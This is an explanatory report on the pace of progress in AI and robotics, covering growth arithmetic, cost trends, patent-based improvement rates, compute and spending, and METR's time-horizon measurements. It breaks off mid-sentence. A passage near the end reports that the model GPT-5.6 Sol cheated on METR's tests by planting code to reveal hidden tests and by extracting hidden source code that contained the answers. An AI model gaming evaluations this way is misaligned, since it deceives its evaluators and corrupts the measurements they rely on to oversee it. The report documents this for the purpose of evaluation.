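# Fast and slow progress in AI and robotics, and the problems that may stay unsolved

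## What exponential progress means and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) builds computer systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Robotics builds machines that act in the physical world. Both fields advance unevenly. Measured performance doubles within months in some areas, improves by a few per cent a year in others, and has barely moved for decades in a few. Popular accounts often call all of this progress "exponential". The word has an exact meaning, and any comparison of the fields depends on it.

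### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. A robot whose walking speed rises by 0.1 metres per second each year gains one metre per second in its first decade and one more in its second. A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every period. At 10% a year, it reaches 2.6 times its starting value after ten years, 6.7 times after twenty and 117 times after fifty. The time it takes to double, called the doubling time, stays the same. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 1% interest grow exponentially but take 70 years to double.

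A quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every T years equals x₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. If g is the yearly growth rate (0.10 for 10%), then T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses the equivalent form p₀e^(μt) for the costs of 53 technologies, with a negative μ where costs fall. It starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many other technologies also improve exponentially, most of them much more slowly.

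| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 234 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 72 years |
| 41% | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 228% | 7 months | 5.8 years |

A quantity that falls by a fixed percentage each year halves slightly sooner than one growing at the same rate doubles. For example, a cost that drops by 10% a year halves in 6.6 years, while a quantity growing by 10% a year takes 7.3 years to double.

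The last column of the table comes from a formula for the arrival of a trend at a target:

years to the target = log₂(remaining factor) ÷ doublings per year

The remaining factor is the target divided by the present value, and its log₂ is the number of doublings needed. A factor of 8 takes three doublings, and a factor of 1,000 takes about ten. All five rows show exponential growth, but the arrival times range from under six years to more than two centuries. Only the bottom two arrival times fall within the medium term, which is three to ten years from now. Over ten years, a quantity growing 10% a year grows by a factor of 2.6, one that doubles every two years by a factor of 32, and one that doubles every seven months by a factor of about 145,000.

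Underestimating the target matters more when progress is slow. If the target is set ten times too low, reaching the real one takes another 3.3 doublings. That adds about two years if capability doubles every seven months, and about 24 years if it grows 10% a year.

### S-curves

The arrival formula assumes that the growth rate holds, but no physical quantity doubles forever. Growth that starts exponentially and then flattens towards a ceiling traces an S-curve. The most common version, the logistic curve, obeys the equation y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L), where y is the growing quantity, y′ its speed of growth, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. When y is 1% of L, the term in brackets equals 0.99 and the curve looks like an exponential. The amount added each year rises until y reaches half of L, the inflection point, and falls after that.

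Early measurements of an S-curve reveal its growth rate, k, well but its ceiling, L, hardly at all. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a family of S-curves whose ceilings range from 0.5 to 5. The curves coincide exactly until each nears half its own ceiling, so no number of perfect measurements before that point could tell them apart. Real technologies can behave similarly. If a product's first buyers differ from everyone else, their purchases contain no information about how many others will follow.

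*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, warns that an S-curve fitted to data is biased toward flattening as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. Forecasters of "peak oil" have predicted an imminent decline in world production for decades while production kept rising.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had reported that their "time horizon" was doubling every seven months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes in half of its attempts. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their curve fitted much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But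 it had an extra adjustable parameter and was fitted to minimise exactly this error, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. The next model released was above the curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts.

That miss counts against the fitted ceiling, but much less against the explanation Ge and colleagues offer for the trend. They suppose that several technologies, each following its own S-curve, multiply one another's effects, so the total looks exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. The airspeed record followed a similar course. Jets replaced propellers, each generation of engine reached its limits, and the record then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody wanted to pay for a successor. When a trend's causes are unknown, Astral Codex Ten suggests expecting it to last about as long again as it already has. That is a sensible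 default for someone who knows nothing else, but even modest knowledge of what drives the trend should override it.

### Capability, cost, reliability and spread of use

"Progress" can refer to at least four things, which need not improve together: capability, cost, reliability and spread. For a self-driving car, capability is the hardest trip it can complete at all, cost is the price per kilometre, reliability is how rarely it fails, and spread is the number of such cars on the road. A video of one successful trip is evidence of capability but gives almost no evidence about the other three.

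Adoption is the one measure for which forecasters often know the ceiling in advance, since it cannot exceed 100% of possible users. An S-curve is therefore a safer assumption for adoption than for capability.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the gap between capability and reliability. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. The tasks came from two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), one for general assistance and one for customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times, and the researchers also reworded the instructions and introduced faults into the tools. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but the study's combined reliability score rose only a little.

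That score rewards consistency, so an agent that fails a task five times out of five is rated perfectly consistent, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores close to zero. The average also hides uneven progress, since newer models judged their own confidence better but were little more consistent. The failure rate, a simpler measure of reliability, falls whenever accuracy rises, but the study adds that users often cannot tell which attempts will fail. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable without a person checking its work.

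### The arithmetic of many steps

A difference in reliability that is barely noticeable on a single step can become large over a long task. If a system succeeds at each step with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A system that succeeds at 99% of steps therefore completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99.9% completes it 90% of the time.

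*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a level s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the limit is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%, so improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point allows tasks ten times as long.

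The same arithmetic explains why a system can look nearly finished for years. Going from 90% success to 99.9% means cutting the failure rate from 10% to 0.1%, a factor of 100. If the failure rate halves every year, which is fast by the standards of most technologies, that takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 years.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On that assumption, the tasks an agent completes 90% of the time are a seventh as long as those it completes half the time, and those it completes 99% of the time are a seventieth as long. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the length by ten, which adds about two years if task length doubles every seven months. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gives up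 the constant rate and accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, which showed that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task proceeds. Agents then do better on very long tasks than a constant rate predicts and worse on short ones, so the 99% length is probably shorter still. How much shorter is very uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give lengths that differ twentyfold.

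Steps are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total as they received words from the list. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of those that answered without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Mistakes already in the record made new ones more likely, even in larger models, though not in models trained to reason before answering. In other settings, a system can notice and repair an error, which improves its chance of success. A real system can therefore do better or worse than the baseline pⁿ.

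Multiplication also explains bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the unsolved part of a problem that limits overall performance, however good the other parts become. Suppose a household robot recognises a shirt, plans the fold and reaches for the cloth with 99.9% reliability each, but grips the cloth correctly only 80% of the time. It would then fold 79.8% of shirts. Perfecting everything except the grip would raise that only to 80%.

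### Why the choice of scale matters

The robot's grip also shows how one improvement can produce two quite different graphs. Suppose the failure rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over three product generations. The success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and seems to be levelling off, while the average number of attempts per failure grows exponentially, from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a similar example from chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating of players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, and 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. It is therefore also accurate to say that the programs have improved exponentially, as measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

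Scores with a maximum cause the most confusion. Once systems score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. This is called saturation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls such measures "meek" and those without an upper bound "mighty". On a fixed benchmark, weak and strong models both end up near the top, even as the gap in the computing power behind them grows. The scoring rule can matter as much as the maximum. In *StepBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand procedures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put 86.8% of two-step lists in exactly the right order, but only 33.1% of lists with nine or more steps. When answers were scored by closeness to the right order, its score fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

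One objection to measuring general capability directly is that it has no natural unit. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies an old classification of scales to this problem. An ordinal scale only ranks things. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length and price do. Exponential growth is defined by ratios, so measuring it requires a ratio scale.

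Attempts to build a general scale of AI capability still depend on assumptions about how benchmark scores relate to capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one number per model by assuming that scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve. The main reason it gives for this choice is simplicity. The resulting ranking is informative, but the size of the gaps between models depends partly on the assumed curve.

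*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the seven-month trend to conclude that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030", but the data measure the length of tasks rather than capability. A person who can carry out a year-long project handles tasks some 2,000 times as long as a person who can manage an hour's work, yet few would call the first person 2,000 times as capable. Task length may track economic value, since employers pay for labour by time, but that is a claim about value rather than capability, and prices are a better test of it.

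The objection does not apply to costs, task lengths and failure rates, which all have a true zero, so their doubling or halving times are meaningful. Farmer and Lafond study only unit costs, partly because these are comparable across technologies. Cost can also be tracked for a quality that has no natural unit. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on a capability scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, and neither choice affects the index. Measurement still takes judgement, and METR (2026) reported that its time-horizon result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the runs.

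Changing the scale also leaves the predicted arrival date the same, because it changes the target along with the trend. A straight line in Elo is an exponential in winning odds, and both reach a given strength on the same day. The forecaster has to find a scale on which progress has been steady and then state the target on that scale.

### Slow, stalled and impossible problems

No single scale covers AI and robotics, so each subfield needs measures of its own.

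| Subfield | What it involves | Measures with a true zero |
|---|---|---|
| Language and reasoning | Answering questions, drafting, drawing conclusions | Rate of false answers, price per answer |
| Coding | Writing and repairing software | Length of task completed, rate of faulty changes |
| Mathematics | Calculating and proving theorems | Error rate, cost per solved problem |
| Computer use | Operating websites and programs as a person would | Failures per task, time per task |
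| Driving | Moving vehicles through traffic | Distance between crashes or human interventions |
| Walking | Moving on legs over varied ground | Distance between falls, energy per kilometre |
| Manipulation | Grasping, inserting, folding and assembling objects | Failed attempts per thousand, objects handled per hour |
| Robot hardware | Motors, batteries, sensors and hands | Price, energy stored per kilogram, hours between breakdowns |

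A subfield that lags on these measures may be slow, stalled or facing an impossible problem. Energy prices show the difference between slow and stalled. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, according to Farmer and Lafond. That is slower than for computer chips, but the decline compounds, and the arrival formula gives a date for any target price. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, so the formula has zero doublings per year to work with and gives no date. Progress on a stalled problem may resume when someone finds a new method or a reason to pay for one, but the problem's past record contains little information about when.

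A problem is impossible if mathematics or physics rules out a solution. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner could lose a game that starts from a losing position, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Other limits come only from the method in use. For example, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network far short of what the same computing power could achieve. Both kinds of limit look like the same flat line on a graph, so telling them apart takes an argument about the cause.

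## Long-run records of cost and performance

The arrival formula assumes that a growth rate will hold, and a researcher can use old price records to test how often that happens. The researcher can pick a past date, extend the trend from before that date, and compare the forecast with what followed.

### Moore's law as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond ran this test on cost records, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most are chemicals, and the rest include computer hardware, energy, food and DNA sequencing. On average, DNA sequencing became 57% cheaper each year, transistors 39%, PVC 7% and aluminium 2%. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This selection probably makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they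 were, since nobody at the time could have known which technologies would keep improving. It also means the test provides little evidence about whether a stalled technology will start improving.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of cost, assuming that costs return to the line after an unusual year. In a random walk, costs have no tendency to return, because each year's change starts from wherever the previous year's shock left them. Shocks therefore accumulate, and forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they are.

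If the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is K² × (τ + τ²/m), provided the shocks are independent. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows each year. For a ten-year forecast, the sum in brackets is 30 with five yearly changes and about 13 with 33. Short records therefore make long forecasts much less reliable, and most records of modern AI go back only three to six years.

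Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of prices. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Unusually fast or slow progress in one year tended to continue into the next. Once the model allowed for this, it matched the errors well. At horizons beyond 11 years, where there are fewer data, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

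In their solar forecast, with 33 yearly changes, μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15, the full formula puts the most likely price after ten years at 37% of the starting price. The 95% range runs from 9% to 153%, and there is about one chance in twelve that the price will not have fallen.

For solar modules, one standard deviation of the error in a ten-year forecast equals about seven years of average progress. For transistors, the same formula gives a wider range of prices but an error of only 2.3 years, because transistor costs fell five times as fast. Technologies in the data that improved faster were generally more volatile, but volatility rose less than proportionally with the speed of improvement. The arrival date of a slow technology is therefore usually harder to forecast than that of a fast one.

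### Wright's law

Moore's law relates cost to time, while Wright's law relates it to experience, measured by cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Wright's law goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft and holds that each doubling of cumulative production lowers the unit cost by the same percentage. It can be written as y = y₀ + ωx, where y is the logarithm of unit cost and x is the logarithm of cumulative production, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^ω. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules, a 23% fall per doubling. Their estimates imply falls of 44% for transistors and 5% for wind turbines.

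Lafond and colleagues compared forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law for 51 products. They used the true figures for future production in the Wright's law forecasts, which was a large advantage because a real forecaster would also have to predict those figures. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

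Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tie because cumulative production grows almost exponentially. It adds up many years of output, so booms and slumps largely cancel out. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r a year, Wright's law implies that log cost changes by ωr a year, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. For solar modules, r was 0.318, so ωr is −0.121, which equals the measured μ.

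Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production departs from its trend. If a government subsidy raises production, for instance, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Which forecast is more reliable depends on how much higher production lowers costs. It may lower them through practice and larger factories, but lower costs also raise sales, and the historical correlation alone cannot separate the two effects.

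### Improvement rates estimated from patents

Cost records cover only a few dozen technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 "domains", which together contain 97% of the US patents granted from 1976 to mid-2015. A domain is a set of inventions that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge. The researchers found domains by looking for patents that shared both a class in the US patent system and a class in the international one.

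The estimates are based on patent citations. Each patent cites earlier ones, and a patent is "central" if many chains of citations between older and newer inventions pass through it. Technologies with central patents tend to improve faster, possibly because they benefit more from advances elsewhere. Singh and colleagues measured each patent's centrality three years after its grant. Older patents and patents in some fields collect more citations, so the researchers compared the result with 1,000 randomly rewired citation networks that preserved these differences. They then ranked each patent from 0 to 1 against others granted in the same year.

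The equation for estimating a domain's improvement rate from its centrality comes from a fit to 30 technologies with measured performance records. Leaving aside a small statistical correction, it is k = e^(6.217X − 4.974), where X is the domain's average centrality and k its yearly improvement rate. An increase of 0.1 in X multiplies the estimated rate by 1.86.

The estimated improvement rates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management software. The average is 19%, but more than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 domains exceed 36.5%, the estimated rate for computer chips. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, while the slowest include candles, handles and tow hitches. The number of patents in a domain, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in rates. Singh and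 colleagues suggest that advances borrowed from other fields matter more, and that software benefits from having parts that interact little.

These percentages are values of k in the paper's formula for performance, Q = Q₀e^(kt), not ordinary compound growth rates. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) explicitly defines k as the slope of the logarithm of performance over time. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 / k. For slow domains, the compound growth formula gives nearly the same result. For the fastest domain, the doubling time is 3.6 months, whereas the compound growth formula would give seven.

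| Domain | Estimated rate (k) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Network management software | 228.8% | 3.6 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
| Digital watermarking and image analysis | 42.1% | 1.6 years |
| Electrical and magnetic measurement | 21.0% | 3.3 years |
| Non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.2 years |
| Electric motors and engines | 8.8% | 7.9 years |
| Handheld cutting and drilling tools | 2.8% | 25 years |

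Singh and colleagues name fewer than 90 of their domains, and none of these is for robots or touch sensors. The closest is electrical and magnetic measurement, which is a poor substitute for a robot's sense of touch. Many of the slowest domains belong to furniture and household goods or to a broad international class that groups robot arms with hand tools. The named examples from that class are products such as nail guns and handles, so they are not evidence about robots.

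The general ranking is more reliable than the individual rates. In earlier work on the 30 measured technologies, a closely related measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, which left about a third of the variation unexplained. The measured rates ranged only from 3.1% to 65% a year (Benson and Magee, 2018, *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*), so an estimate of 228.8% relies on extending the equation far beyond its data. Individual estimates can also depend heavily on how patents are sorted. Allowing a patent to count in several domains instead of one barely changed the average rate, but it moved one domain's rate by 76 percentage points.

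The slow rate for batteries has some independent support. IPWatchdog, a patent news site, reports that batteries were among the slower improvers in the same research group's earlier analysis of 28 domains, and that the patent-based rates in that analysis closely matched measured ones.

### Recent trends in AI

The computing power, or compute, that developers use to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The dashboard gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold growth a year.

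The chips themselves have improved much more slowly. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A 49% annual gain is fast for most industries but ordinary for computer hardware. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the number of transistors a dollar buys rose by about 65% a year.

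Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. It improves when better algorithms or data reduce the compute needed to reach the same capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it improves about threefold a year. The estimate is based on the falling price of a given benchmark score, with the falling cost of hardware divided out, and covers only openly available models to limit the effect of competition on prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other estimates, which give similar halving times of six to eight months for the compute needed.

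Other estimates differ widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) concludes that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. The estimates differ partly because a measure that holds data fixed leaves out some gains that a catch-up measure includes.

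Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute. Some algorithms gain a larger advantage over older ones as models get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one such algorithm can look like a steady series of new inventions while compute grows. If compute stopped growing, much of the measured progress would stop too.

The price of using AI has fallen fastest of all. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Using data from April 2023 to March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions fell fortyfold a year. For other performance levels and tests, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest falls came in the final year of the data, so they may not continue.

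*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much slower declines in the price per token, the small unit of text that companies charge for. These prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. The two results are compatible because the models within a price class also get better. A customer who wants last year's quality can move to a cheaper class, but one who always wants the best model may save little.

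### Recent trends in robots

Robot hardware has no comparable set of yearly records, and the evidence comes in several different forms. The patent estimates imply that battery performance doubles about every five years and motor performance about every eight. These estimates are for performance in general, so the battery figure is not a forecast of energy stored per kilogram, which also has a physical limit.

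The best evidence on gears concerns supply. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most robot joints need a precision gear, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. A humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that current world output of reducers could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the number made in 2025. It forecasts that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Dexterous hands would use up this supply much faster. Each hand of the current version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators, the motorised units that move its joints. If many manufacturers adopted such designs, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

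Prices of complete robots have fallen most clearly for four-legged machines. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers now sell them for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics, the American pioneer, and that basic models cost about $1,600. This compares different companies' products, which may differ in quality, so it cannot be used to calculate a yearly rate of decline.

| Field | Series | Yearly change | Doubling or halving time |
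|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Compute for training leading language models | ×5 | 5.2 months |
| AI | Chip performance per dollar | ×1.49 | 1.7 years |
| AI | Algorithmic efficiency | ×3 (estimates from ×1.6 to ×60) | 7.6 months (18 months to 2 months) |
| AI | Price of a given benchmark score | ÷5 to ÷10 | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Robots | Batteries, general performance (patent estimate) | ×1.14 | 5.2 years |
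| Robots | Electric motors, general performance (patent estimate) | ×1.09 | 7.9 years |
| Robots | Precision gears, world output (minimum forecast to 2030) | ×1.4 | 2 years |
| Robots | Touch sensors | Not among the named patent domains | – |
| Robots | Price of a four-legged robot | Over 90% below Boston Dynamics; no yearly rate | – |

Wright's law suggests that the trend in robot prices could change if production grew much faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoids has been doubling every six months and that of robot arms every eight years. If cumulative production grew at the same pace and each doubling cut costs by 23%, as with solar modules, humanoids would become about 41% cheaper each year and robot arms only 3%. But they warn that the humanoid trend starts from just 16,000 machines in 2025, most bought for research or marketing, and is unlikely to last unless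 the robots become useful.

### How long AI spending can keep growing

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, and together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. If spending stayed level, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

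AI companies' spending on compute and infrastructure cannot grow at its present rate for long. In a November 2026 analysis listed among Epoch AI's *Publications*, Josh You estimated that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Four more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of US annual output.

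Epoch AI expects the trends in training to continue through 2030, but its dashboard gives no estimate of the most that companies could spend. The pace will probably be hard to maintain even until then, because chip sales are growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. At present rates, the largest training runs would grow 625-fold in four years, while chip sales would grow only 39-fold. The largest run would then need 16 times its present share of new chips, unless it lasted longer.

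Construction plans suggest the same. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so the computing power of the largest site would slightly more than double each year. Developers can combine several sites or train for longer, so the size of the largest site does not strictly limit training.

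Models that control robots have more room to grow before they reach these limits. In Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-2025, the largest models for manipulation typically used about 1% of the compute of leading AI models in other fields. Closing a hundredfold gap at fivefold growth a year would take just under three years. However, Epoch AI doubts that a lack of compute is holding these models back.

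## Tests of AI on computer work

Researchers test how much work AI systems can do by giving them tasks and scoring the results. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. The professionals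 start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code would be faster.

METR connects an AI model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR finalises the scores.

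The last step is to fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. In METR's task set β averages about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks.

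METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. With β at 0.6, it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes in this example. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 36 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, so METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same.

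The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. On any particular two-hour task, a model with that horizon may have a chance of success far above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks roughly that long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

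### The trend since 2019

METR's original set contained 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours. The seven-month doubling time comes from testing leading models released between 2019 and 2025 on these tasks. In January 2026 METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. The revised set contained 228 tasks.

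| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated growth rate depends more on the starting year than on the revision. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of 3.6-fold a year, and one of 89 days means 17-fold. The revision made recent growth look faster because it lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

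| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

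The first five rows come from the January revision. METR corrected an error in its analysis that March, so its current figures for these models may differ somewhat. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and does not take the 12 hours literally.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones. Going from 5.3 hours to a 40-hour week takes just under three doublings, or ten to eleven months at that pace.

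Outside analysts have found the doubling time more reliable than the horizons. METR treats its measurements of how long tasks take people as exact, although some are based on few attempts or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the doubling time. The doubling time would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. This could happen if, for instance, METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

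*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a second reanalysis, casts more doubt on the trend. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Without this assumption, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the trend for those years probably overstates how much they improved. The growth since early 2025 has been above 30 minutes, where METR's assumption holds fairly well.

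### Too few long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and it is running out of tasks that models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks longer than that from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond any task in the set, and the crossing point depends on a handful of results. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

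Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

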